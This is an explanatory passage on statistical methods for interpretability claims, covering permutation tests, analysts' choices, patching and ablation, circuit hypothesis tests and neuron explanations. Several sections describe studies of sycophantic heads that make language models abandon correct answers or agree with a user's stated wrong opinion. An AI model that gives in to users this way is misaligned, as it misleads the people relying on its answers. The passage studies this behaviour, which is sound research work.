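A permutation test can use all the data if it repeats the selection of the best head on every shuffle. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for heads whose output predicts whether a language model will give up a correct answer when the user objects. They measured how well each head separated the two outcomes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then shuffled the outcomes among the conversations about each question, scored every head again and recorded only the highest score. After 200 shuffles, they set the cut-off at the 95th percentile of those highest scores.

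If the labels meant nothing, the best of all the heads would exceed this cut-off only about one time in 20, even in the largest model, which has 1,920 heads. A head that passes is therefore unlikely to have scored high just because so many heads were tested. Every head receives the same shuffled labels, so the test also accounts for relationships between heads. The original plan was to use only 20 shuffles, but the cut-off would then have depended on one or two extreme values. With 200 shuffles it depends on about ten, so it is still a rough estimate.

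### Counting the analyst's choices

A researcher may also try several scores or cut-offs and report the most favourable. A permutation test can account for this too, if it repeats the whole search on each shuffle.

Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, did this for 192 heads in six layers of Google's Gemma 4 31B. The question was whether heads that copy words in English also matter when the model's layers do tasks without language, such as copying strings of bits. Bektursun scored each head's attention to matching words in 95 English sentences. Separately, Bektursun removed each head and measured the increase in errors on four non-language tasks. Four heads that were among the two most important for at least one task were also among the 38 with the highest copying scores. If four heads were drawn at random, the probability that all of them would be in the top 38 is:

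(38 × 37 × 36 × 35) / (192 × 191 × 190 × 189) = 0.0013

The result depends on where the top group ends.

| Size of the top group | Named heads in it | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 of 4 | 0.055 |
| 30 | 3 of 4 | 0.012 |
| 31 | 4 of 4 | 0.0006 |
| 38 | 4 of 4 | 0.0013 |
| 45 | 4 of 4 | 0.0027 |

Bektursun decided in advance to select heads that scored at least 1.5 times the average, which gave 38 heads. To account for other possible choices, Bektursun shuffled the scores among the heads 10,000 times and took the best result from each shuffle across three attention scores and three group sizes (30, 38 and 50).

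| Choices counted | p-value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0013 |
| Three scores | 0.0013 |
| Three group sizes | 0.0037 |
| Both | 0.0133 |

Searching over three scores should roughly triple the p-value. It does once the group sizes are included, so the 0.0013 for three scores looks too low. The final figure is about right, because the probability that four random heads are all in the top 50 is 0.0042, and three chances to succeed raise it to about 0.013.

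However, the removal experiments singled out five heads, and the fifth ranked only 114th for copying. Bektursun reports this and calculates a p-value of 0.006 for four successes out of five, but the shuffles include only the four heads that succeeded. By the same arithmetic, the probability that at least four of five random heads are in the top 50 is 0.017, and accounting for the three scores raises it to about 0.05. The evidence for the coincidence is therefore weaker than 0.013 suggests.

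#### Shuffling only within layers

Bektursun shuffled scores across all six layers. This makes the test too easy to pass if both measures favour the same layer for unrelated reasons.

Ha and colleagues found a clear case of this problem in two training runs of the same video model, which started from different random values. Their rule selected 16 of the 448 heads in one run and 23 in the other. Chance would give an overlap of 16 × 23 / 448 = 0.82 heads, but the runs shared five (p = 0.0007). All five were in the first layer, where each run had selected 8 of the 16 heads. Given those selections, chance would give 8 × 8 / 16 = 4 shared heads in that layer, and the probability of five or more is 0.31, so the overlap is no evidence that the rule picks out the same individual heads in both runs.

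In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) avoids this error by shuffling heads only within their own layers. Pandey ranked heads twice, once by how much their output changes between true and false statements, and once by how much it changes between prompts in which a user states a right or a wrong belief. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 heads were in the top 15 of both rankings, about 12 times the number expected by chance. None of 10,000 shuffles within layers matched the real overlap in any of the eight models tested, so a tendency for the top heads in both rankings to come from the same layers can't explain it.

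However, some heads may respond strongly to almost any difference between prompts, and shuffling within layers doesn't account for that. When Pandey compared the heads with those for unrelated contrasts, such as sentiment or topic, the overlap was still four to seven times the chance level. For contrasts that involve correctness, it was 12 to 25 times the chance level. The overlap for unrelated contrasts is a more realistic baseline than the overlap for random heads.

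In the Gemma study, Bektursun removed each of the 32 heads in layer 26 from a system trained to control a simulated robot. Removing heads with higher copying scores did less damage, with a rank correlation of 0.37 in the unexpected direction. Bektursun concludes that the copying score identifies a pattern across the six layers but doesn't predict which head in a layer matters most.

### Defensible choices that change the answer

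Researchers can also affect a result without searching, because every analysis involves choices that another competent person might make differently. The method that Alam examined compares each head's output with a reference vector, but the published description doesn't specify which layer the vector comes from. The method selects ten heads under each of two reasonable readings, and only two heads are on both lists. Splitting the data would not reveal this problem, because the two halves gave almost the same scores under a single reading, with a correlation of about 0.95.

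Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such choices can change a claim about a circuit. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file documentation on how those systems work. Mahale argues that a circuit is useful evidence for that documentation only if a second competent analyst would file a compatible account.

Mahale studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences about Mary and John, varying seven choices, including how to disable connections, how to measure a circuit's performance, how to set its size and how to word the prompts. Every option came from published software, and Mahale fixed the plan in advance. The options gave 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a claim about which layers are mainly responsible for the behavior and how many components are involved.

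| Claim | Share of analyses |
|---|---|
| Mainly early layers, many components | 41.1% |
| Mainly late layers, few components | 28.5% |
| Seven other claims | 30.4% |

The two most common claims contradict each other about where in the model the computation happens. Two analyses chosen at random led to different claims 73.2% of the time, and half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their connections. Agreeing on one analysis choice in advance reduced the disagreement only slightly.

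| What the analysts agree on | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| How to disable connections | 70.1% |
| How to measure performance | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the claim | 27.1% |

Among circuits with fewer than 5,000 connections, about 45% of same-size pairs disagree. The last figure is lower because it includes larger circuits, which involve so many components that they all lead to the same claim.

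Among circuits of the same size, 27.5% of pairs of circuits found by the methods led to different claims, compared with 42.3% of pairs of random circuits. The pooled data had suggested that random circuits were more consistent, because random circuits above a certain size can lead to only one claim. The methods therefore find something real, even though the resulting claims are unstable.

Bayat Makou and colleagues showed that different circuits can do the same work, which might make the disagreement harmless. Mahale checked whether the circuits were right on the same examples. Any two circuits agreed on about 60% of the examples, but circuits with the same accuracy would agree almost as often by chance. The circuits therefore don't appear to be interchangeable.

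The 73.2% figure may overstate the problem. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right on about 51% of examples, close to guessing between two names. An analyst who required a circuit to do the task would reject these. Some performance measures also measure different things, such as what a circuit can do alone and what the model loses without it, so their results can differ without conflicting. One measure supplied 52% of the surviving circuits because nearly all the analyses that used it produced a circuit, while 63% to 78% of those that used the other measures did not. The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale has planned a replication on a second model.

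Mahale proposes that anyone who makes such a claim should list the defensible analysis options, cite a source for each, and report the share of analyses that support the most common claim. The study considers minimum shares of 80%, 90% and 95%, but the share for the GPT-2 result is only 41%.

The same procedure works for a single head. A researcher could run 16 analyses by combining two thresholds, two parsers, two scores (sieve bias and the odds ratio) and two treatments of the marker tokens. If the head passes in 15 of them, its label hardly depends on the analyst's choices. If it passes in only nine, the claim should state the choices under which it holds.

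## Testing whether the component affects the output

A head can pass its attention test in all 16 of those analyses and still have almost no influence on the model's output. Attention weights determine only the proportions in which a head mixes the value vectors. The head's output also depends on the vectors themselves, and its effect on the model's output depends on later layers.

In the first example, a head's attention weight from "chased" to "cat" was 0.53. Suppose one entry of the value vector is 5.0 for "mice" and 0.1 for the other three tokens.

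| Token | Attention weight | Value | Contribution to the head's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| cat | 0.53 | 0.1 | 0.053 |
| chased | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.020 |
| mice | 0.20 | 5.0 | 1.000 |

"Cat" receives the most attention, but "mice" supplies 93% of this part of the output. If all four values were equal, the output would be the same whatever the attention weights were. This mismatch also occurs in trained models, such as Llama-3-8B, where attention sinks have large weights but very small value vectors.

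The model adds the head's output to the token's vector, but later layers may not use that output. Another head may supply the same information, so removing one of the two changes little. After a few layers, the vector at "cat" also contains information from the surrounding words, so attention to that position isn't necessarily attention to the word.

### The dispute over attention as an explanation

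This gap between attention and effect was the subject of a well-known dispute in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time, with a single layer of attention on top. The attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as the change in the output after deleting the word. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction. For many inputs, Jain and Wallace could also construct very different weights that gave almost the same prediction.

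In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative weights separately for each input, whereas a trained network produces its weights by one rule for all inputs. So they trained whole networks to make the same predictions as the original network with different attention weights. They then gave the original and alternative weights to a simpler model that processes each word on its own. The original weights helped this model more, which suggests that they contain information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only one possible.

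The reply is good evidence that trained attention weights aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't show that a large weight has a large effect. It also strengthens one of the original doubts, because on some of the datasets, networks forced to spread their attention evenly classified text almost as well as the originals. On those datasets, no attention pattern could have mattered much, however clear it looked. The dispute was also about explaining single predictions, whereas a claim about a component's role covers a population of inputs. For both kinds of claim, the relevant evidence comes from changing something inside the network and measuring the output.

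### Adding a copying test

An easier first step is to look at what a head writes as well as where it attends. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*. Among the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they had found ten that carry a user's stated opinion to the end of the prompt, and they wanted to know whether these were just induction heads.

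They counted a head as an induction head only if it scored above the 95th percentile on both parts of the usual definition, attention and copying. They tested the heads on 30 sequences in which 50 random tokens appear twice. They measured attention with the prefix-matching score, and copying by how much the head's output directly raises the score of the correct next token, compared with 512 random tokens that were not in the sequence. Seven heads met both thresholds, and none of them was one of the ten opinion heads.

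About 51 heads exceed the 95th percentile on each measure, and seven exceed it on both, so roughly 44 of the heads with the highest attention scores failed the copying test. If the two measures were unrelated, two or three heads would pass both, and seven or more would pass only about 1% of the time. The measures are therefore related, but the attention score alone is a poor predictor of which heads copy. The count of seven depends on the percentile chosen.

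The copying score doesn't account for the size of the head's output, so a head could pass both tests even if its output is too small to change any answer. The score also covers only the head's direct effect on the prediction, not its effects through later layers.

### Ablation and activation patching

To measure a component's effect, a researcher changes its output and lets the rest of the model run as usual. Ablation replaces the output with zeros or with its average over many inputs. Activation patching replaces it with the output that the same component produced on a different input.

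The result of the test can depend as much on what replaces the component's output as on the component itself. Suppose a model is completing "The key near the cabinets", and the researcher measures the model's raw score for "is" minus its score for "are". One attention head adds 2.5 to this difference on that prompt and 1.5 on "The keys near the cabinets". Half of the prompts are singular and half are plural, so the head adds 2.0 on average.

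| Replacement for the head's output | What the head then adds | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2.5 |
| Average over all prompts | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Output on the plural prompt | 1.5 | 1.0 |

This head mostly raises the score for "is" by a constant amount, whatever the subject. Zero ablation removes this constant part too, so it greatly overstates the head's importance for agreement. Patching avoids this because it removes only the part of the head's output that differs between the two prompts.

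Chen and colleagues used both methods. They asked factual questions with four possible answers, with and without a sentence in which the user states a wrong answer. They then copied each head's output from the prompt without the opinion into the prompt with it. For each run, they subtracted the score of the user's answer from the score of the model's original answer, and calculated:

recovery = (difference after patching − difference with the opinion) / (difference without the opinion − difference with the opinion)

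If the difference is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and 1 after patching, the recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5. Patching the four strongest opinion heads together reduced the share of questions on which the model agreed with the user from 100% to 13.5%. The share started at 100% because Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which the model gave in to the user's wrong opinion, so the result applies only to those questions.

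Zero ablation tested whether removing a head has side effects. Removing a single opinion head raised accuracy on prompts with a wrong opinion by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy on prompts without one by at most 6. Patching couldn't have revealed that drop, because it doesn't change anything the head does identically on both prompts.

### Five tests for a circuit

Researchers can apply the same interventions to a whole circuit. They keep the circuit's connections and replace the signals on all the others, or do the reverse to see what the model can do without the circuit. This usually gives a single figure for how closely the circuit matches the full model. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) point out that such a figure means little without something to compare it with. They propose five tests, each with its own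 null hypothesis.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Reference for the comparison | The circuit passes if the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40% to 60% of inputs | The full model | Does not reject it |
| Independence | Without the circuit, the model's scores are unrelated to its normal scores | The same scores paired at random | Does not reject it |
| Minimality | Removing a given connection has a larger effect than removing a superfluous one in over 90% of comparisons | Random connections added to the circuit | Does not reject it for any connection |
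| Sufficiency | The circuit matches the model better than a random circuit does in at most 90% of comparisons | 100 random circuits | Rejects it |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit in at most 90% of comparisons | 100 random circuits | Rejects it |

The minimality test compares connections in the circuit with superfluous ones, but nobody knows in advance which connections are superfluous. Shi and colleagues therefore add a random path from the model's input to its output and assume that it does nothing useful. They then remove one of the path's connections and record the change in the score. Repeating this 1,000 or 10,000 times gives the reference distribution. They use the Bonferroni correction because they test every connection in the circuit.

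For sufficiency and partial necessity, the researcher can make the test harder by using larger random circuits. With 100 random circuits and a significance level of 5%, the circuit being tested has to win at least 96 comparisons.

The p-values in the last three tests account for chance in which random circuits or connections the researcher drew, but not in which prompts were in the dataset, because every comparison uses the same prompts. A circuit that beats random circuits in 100 out of 100 comparisons on 40 prompts might not do so on other prompts.

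#### Results for six circuits

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. Two are in small transformers built with Tracr, which compiles a program into a transformer, so the correct circuit is known. Two more, the induction and docstring circuits, are in small trained transformers. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. The last two are in GPT-2 small. One completes the sentences about Mary and John, and the other continues sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

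| Circuit | Inputs on which it outscores the full model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (both) | None, always tied | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Contradictory |
| Mary and John | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The original table uses ticks for passes, but its caption says a tick means the null hypothesis was rejected. If the caption were right, the two circuits known to be correct would be the only ones to fail all three tests. The text says a circuit passes a test when the null hypothesis is not rejected, and the Tracr circuits' p-values of 1.000 for independence confirm that ticks mark these passes. The version that Shi and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference has the same caption and the same contradiction about the docstring circuit,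 which passes the minimality test in the table but fails it in an appendix.

The minimality failures were large. Shi and colleagues removed connections one at a time, starting with those that mattered least. They could remove about half of the connections in the published greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the Mary and John circuit, without making either circuit a worse match for the model.

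All four trained circuits did much better on sufficiency. The two in GPT-2 small matched the full model better than random circuits containing 90% of its connections. A large random circuit can still miss essential connections, which makes this result less surprising. If a random circuit included each connection with 90% probability, it would contain all of a given set of 50 connections only 0.5% of the time. The result is still good evidence that the trained circuits are not arbitrary parts of the network.

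Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the network. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, the docstring circuit no longer passed this test. Oddly, removing either of the two GPT-2 circuits did more damage than removing the entire model. This happened only when Shi and colleagues replaced the missing signals with signals from an altered prompt, such as one with 1901 instead of 1973. Replacing every signal this way is the same as running the model normally on the altered prompt, while replacing only the circuit's signals mixes two prompts and may produce an output that suits neither. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

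### Passing a test by failing to reject

In the first three tests, the researcher hopes the null hypothesis is true, so a circuit can pass either because it is good or because the sample is too small to reveal its faults. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault.

A researcher who wanted a circuit to pass the equivalence test could test it on fewer inputs. With 20 inputs, the test rejects the null hypothesis, and the circuit fails, only if the circuit outscores the model on at most 3 inputs or at least 17. A circuit that outscores the model on only 25% of all inputs is clearly worse than the model, but it would pass 77% of the time with 20 inputs, compared with about 0.2% of the time with 200.

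The induction circuit may also have passed the independence test, with a p-value of 0.67, because its dataset had only 40 sequences. Its measure of dependence was 0.001, the same to three decimal places as for the docstring circuit and the Mary and John circuit, which both failed with p-values of 0.01. The measure isn't strictly comparable across tasks, so the match casts doubt on the induction result but doesn't prove it wrong.

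A circuit can also pass the independence test when the model can do the task without it. If the model without the circuit got the same high score on every input, that score would be independent of the full model's scores, because a constant is independent of every variable.

#### Reversing the burden of proof

In a standard equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the circuit and the model differ by at least a set margin. Here, that means the circuit outscores the model on at most 40% of inputs or on at least 60%. The researcher runs a one-tailed test against each limit, and the circuit passes only if the researcher can reject both. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the share lies between 40% and 60%.

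A small sample now makes it harder for the circuit to pass. Even a circuit that outscores the model on exactly half the inputs needs about 70 inputs to pass, so no circuit could have passed with 40 sequences. A circuit with a true share of 50% needs about 214 inputs for an 80% chance of passing.

The share of inputs on which a circuit outperforms the model is a poor measure of whether the two are equivalent. A circuit that copied the model perfectly would tie on every input and score 0%, which is why Shi and colleagues could not run their test on the Tracr circuits. A circuit could also get the ideal score of 50% by doing slightly better than the model on half the inputs and far worse on the other half.

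The average difference in scores avoids both problems. Suppose a researcher decides in advance to call a circuit equivalent to the model if their average scores differ by less than 0.2. In the sample, the circuit scores 0.10 lower than the model on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.9.

| Inputs | 90% interval for the difference | Null hypothesis: no difference | Null hypothesis: a difference of 0.2 or more |
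|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.40 to 0.20 | Not rejected (p = 0.58) | Not rejected |
| 400 | −0.17 to −0.03 | Rejected (p = 0.03) | Rejected |

If a circuit passes whenever a test doesn't find a difference, this one passes with 25 inputs and fails with 400. The equivalence test reverses these results, which makes more sense because only the larger sample shows that the difference is small. However, the researcher has to choose and defend the limit of 0.2.

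### Certifying an effect while watching the results

Patching a large model is slow, so researchers tend to look at the results as they come in and stop when the answer seems clear. The usual p-values and confidence intervals aren't valid when the decision to stop depends on the results. If there is no effect, a researcher who runs a two-tailed test at the 5% level after each of five equal batches will get a significant result at least once about 14% of the time. With ten batches, this rises to about 19%.

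Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity method uses confidence sequences instead. It estimates the mean of a score between 0 and 1 over a stated population of inputs and interventions, as in Asiaee's experiment with handwritten digits. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after every input, and there is at least a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true mean. The researcher can therefore stop testing at any time, for any reason.

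The simplest version divides the 5% error among all possible sample sizes, which makes the intervals wide. After 2,000 inputs the margin is ±0.070, compared with ±0.030 for the equivalent interval with a sample size fixed in advance.

A second version works like a series of bets and takes advantage of scores that vary little. Suppose the claim is that mean recovery is above 0.90. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and bets on each input that its recovery will be above 0.90. With the largest bet Asiaee allows, each input multiplies the gambler's money by:

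1 + 0.5 × (recovery − 0.90)

If the true mean is 0.90 or lower, these bets make no profit on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Once the money reaches 20 units, the researcher can stop and declare the claim supported at the 5% level. Each input with full recovery multiplies the money by 1.05, so even a perfect circuit needs at least 62 inputs to reach 20 units.

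#### Five circuits that all pass

Asiaee applied this to five circuits for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. Each input was a pair of prompts, one normal and one altered. The researcher runs the model on the altered prompt but restores the circuit's heads to their outputs on the normal one. Recovery is the share of the model's original preference for the right name that this brings back.

| Heads in the circuit | Estimated mean recovery | Inputs to certify 90% | Inputs to certify 95% |
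|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

With the simpler intervals, the 13-head circuit needed 1,875 inputs to reach 90%, and the 3-head circuit didn't reach it within the limit of 2,000. The betting method therefore saves a lot of computation.

At 90%, the certificate doesn't distinguish the 3-head circuit from the 13-head one, since they passed after 110 and 102 inputs respectively. Both are well above the threshold, and the number of inputs needed depends mainly on how far above it a circuit is. The estimates suggest that the other ten heads add less than one percentage point of recovery. To check whether that difference is real, a researcher would run both circuits on the same prompts and calculate an interval for the difference, as Asiaee recommends. The certificate also doesn't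 measure how well random heads would do, which is what the sufficiency test is for.

The score has to stay between 0 and 1, so Asiaee counts any recovery above 1 as 1 and any below 0 as 0. Suppose a circuit recovers 1.0 on one input and −1.0 on another, where it pushes the model further towards the wrong name. The average recovery is 0, but the average score is 0.5. A paper that certifies a score limited in this way should also report how many inputs had a recovery outside the limits.

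### How much effects vary between inputs

A mean effect can hide large differences between inputs, just as a mean attention score can. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (revised in 2026) measured these differences for the connections in GPT-2 small. For each connection and input, the researchers replaced the connection's signal with the one from an altered prompt and recorded the exact change in the output. The standard deviation of this change across inputs was often close to half its mean.

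How much the variation between inputs matters depends on the claim. If the effects are normally distributed and their standard deviation is half their mean, about 98% of inputs have an effect in the same direction as the mean. With 100 inputs, the standard error of the mean is only 5% of the mean. The average effect is therefore fairly easy to estimate, but "this connection has an effect of 0.4" would be a poor description of the effect on any one input.

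Few studies measure these effects exactly, because that takes a separate run of the model for every connection and input. The usual shortcut, attribution patching, estimates all the effects at once from gradients, the rates at which the output changes as the internal signals change. With this shortcut, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. When it is, again assuming a normal curve, at least 16% of the estimates have the opposite sign to the mean, and a study needs at least four times as many inputs for the same relative precision.

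The variation also affects which connections end up in a circuit. When the researchers resampled the prompts 100 times with the bootstrap and searched for a circuit each time, two circuits shared on average 56% of the connections found in either. The average was 79% for newly generated datasets and 80% for paraphrased prompts. Resampling the same prompts gave less stable circuits than generating new ones, which is strange because the bootstrap is supposed to imitate new data. One task had no paraphrased prompts, so the averages don't all cover the same tasks and their exact ranking deserves little weight. But all three are too low to treat a circuit from a single dataset as settled.

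A connection whose estimated effect is just above the cut-off in one sample may be just below it in the next, so small errors can change which connections are included in the circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* tentatively suggests reporting a circuit as stable only if the average overlap is at least 80% over 100 or more resamples. A low overlap doesn't prove that the circuits do different things, as the circuits for common and rare words showed.

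### Stating the causal assumptions

In the example of the "is" head, the effect of one head on one prompt was 2.5, 0.5 or 1.0, depending on the intervention. A claim about an effect therefore has to include the intervention, just as a claim about attention has to include the role score. For example, "This head matters for agreement" could become "Replacing this head's output at the last token with its output on the same prompt with a plural subject lowers the score for 'is' relative to 'are' by more than 0.5 on average over prompts of the form 'The key near the cabinets'." A researcher can test that statement with the methods for a single head, including the threshold fixed in advance and the correction for testing many heads.

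Details that look minor can change the result. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* re-examined the Mary and John circuit, which the original study reported as recovering 87% of the model's performance. The circuit did systematically better when the names in the prompts were in one order than in the other. Its score also rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the averages that replaced the missing signals, and it matched the published 87% when that number was only about four. The paper suggests that an average over so few prompts still contains traces of particular names, which push the model towards particular wrong answers.

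A researcher who uses patching also has to assume that the two prompts differ only in the property named in the claim, because the measured effect covers everything that differs between them. In the study of user opinions, this assumption was false at first. Adding a wrong opinion to the prompt also changed the model's answer, so a head with a large effect might have been carrying the opinion, or just producing whatever answer the model had reached.

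Chen and colleagues used a control prompt that contained no opinion to test whether the heads responded specifically to the user's opinion. They swapped the letters of two answer options, so the model's answer changed from D to B for a legitimate reason. Heads in the later layers had similar effects in both experiments (correlation 0.85), so they seem to produce answers in general. In the earlier layers the correlation was only 0.26, and some heads had a strong effect only when the user had stated an opinion. Without the control, the researchers might have given all of these heads the same label.

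The control supports the claim that these heads carry the user's stated opinion, and further tests showed how far that claim extends. When the user described the wrong answer instead of naming it, eight of the ten strongest early heads were the same as before. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", four were the same. This claim therefore fits the evidence better than the claim that the heads make the model give in to the user.

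## Testing claims about neurons and learned features

A neuron produces one number, its activation, for each input or each position in the input. Because it has no attention weights, a role score has to compare its activations with labels that mark where a concept occurs. The rest of the procedure is the same. For example, the claim "more than half of the Wikipedia sentences on which this neuron fires mention a date" specifies a component, a population, a summary and a threshold. It becomes testable once the researcher states how strong an activation must be to count as firing.

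The same applies to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large set. Each feature has its own activation, which is zero on most inputs.

### An overlap cut-off for neurons in image classifiers

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared neurons with about 1,200 visual concepts, using photographs in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials. For each neuron, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all image positions. They marked the regions above that level and compared them with the labelled regions for each concept:

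overlap = (area in both the neuron's and the concept's regions) / (area in either)

Both areas are totals over the whole collection. A neuron counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the overlap is above 0.04. How much this requires depends on the size of the concept:

| Image area the concept covers | Highest possible overlap | Overlap by chance | Share of the neuron's region that must fall on the concept |
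|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.003 | 8% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.005 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.005 | 81% |
| 15% | 0.03 | 0.005 | Impossible |

The cut-off is far above chance in every row, but a neuron can meet it for a small concept even when 92% of the neuron's region lies outside that concept, and no neuron can meet it for a very large concept. Bau and colleagues defend the cut-off of 0.04 by noting that other values change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. This defence supports comparisons between networks more than it supports any one neuron's label.

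They also tested whether individual neurons match concepts better than random mixtures of neurons do. In the last convolutional layer of one classifier, they replaced the 256 neurons with random mixtures that preserve all the layer's information. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. In the BERT illusion study, by contrast, random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. The two studies used different networks and different tests. Annotators of BERT could name any pattern they saw in ten sentences, whereas a detector in the image classifier had to match a predefined concept across a whole image collection.

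### Why the strongest inputs show only one tail

The top 0.5% of positions, like a list of top examples, covers only a neuron's strongest activations and can hide what the neuron responds to more weakly. Suppose a collection has 100,000 sentences, of which 2,000 mention a date. A neuron fires on 5,000 sentences, and 1,000 of those mention a date, including the 20 that activate it most strongly.

Treating "this neuron responds to dates" as a prediction of when the neuron fires gives two measures:

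precision = (date sentences on which it fires) / (all date sentences) = 1,000 / 2,000 = 50%

recall = (date sentences on which it fires) / (all sentences on which it fires) = 1,000 / 5,000 = 20%

Some papers treat the neuron as the predictor instead, which swaps the two names. The top 20 sentences suggest a recall of 100%, but four fifths of the sentences on which the neuron fires have nothing to do with dates. Sampling across the whole activation range reveals this. Here the researcher splits the 5,000 sentences into five equal bands by strength and draws 20 at random from each:

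| Band | Sentences with a date | Dates in a sample of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest 1,000 | 700 | 14 |
| Second 1,000 | 200 | 4 |
| Third 1,000 | 60 | 1 |
| Fourth 1,000 | 30 | 1 |
| Weakest 1,000 | 10 | 0 |
| All 5,000 | 1,000 (20%) | 20 of 100 |

The estimated recall is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 26%. The data from the bands do support the narrower claim that the neuron's strong activations mostly concern dates. This claim may be more useful if weak activations hardly affect later layers, but only an intervention can establish that.

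Precision here is the share of date sentences on which the neuron fires, so estimating it requires sentences on which the neuron doesn't fire. A balanced test set gives a poor estimate. Dates appear in about 1% of non-firing sentences, so a set of 50 firing and 50 non-firing sentences would contain, on average, 10 dates in the first group and 0.5 in the second. The estimated precision would be 10 / 10.5, or 95%, when the true value is 50%. Weighting the groups by their true sizes removes the bias, but there is a 59% chance that the non-firing group contains no dates at all. Sampling 100 date sentences directly is much better, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

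### Testing a written explanation in two ways

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activations from its explanation. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations on ten text excerpts, five with top activations and five random.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, re-examined a random sample of 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and checked whether the neuron fired on them in sentences. To measure recall, they searched a large collection for text on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit the explanation. Average precision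 was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron that was said to respond to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

An explanation with such errors can still get a very high score. Suppose the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron fires only on "2000". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", there is a 0.5% chance that it appears in any of the five random excerpts. The test would therefore miss the error 99.5% of the time, even though the explanation's precision is only 50%.

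Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas GPT-4 had written its explanations from top activations. Part of the low recall therefore comes from testing the explanations on weaker activations than those they were based on. The low precision is harder to explain this way. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56, while random pairings of neurons and explanations scored 0.

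In their second test, the researchers checked whether the neurons affect behaviour. For example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons encode the year, copying in their activations from the same prompt with 2000 instead of 2023 should change the answer to 2001. The researchers ranked neurons by the scores of the relevant explanations and intervened on growing shares of each layer. On most tasks, these neurons had about as much effect as random ones. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect, so the test could detect an effect where one existed. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect.

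Changing a single neuron did not produce the predicted change in the answer on any task tested. But the test requires a complete switch to the new answer, so a single neuron could still shift the probabilities slightly.

### Scores that miss a wrong explanation

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests 18 scoring methods by damaging correct explanations. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the concept's labels to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test labels additional random inputs, doubling the number of labelled inputs, to imitate an explanation that is too broad. A method passes if its score drops noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in every version of both tests.

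| Method | Noticeable drop, missing labels | Noticeable drop, extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | Fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Overlap | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails |

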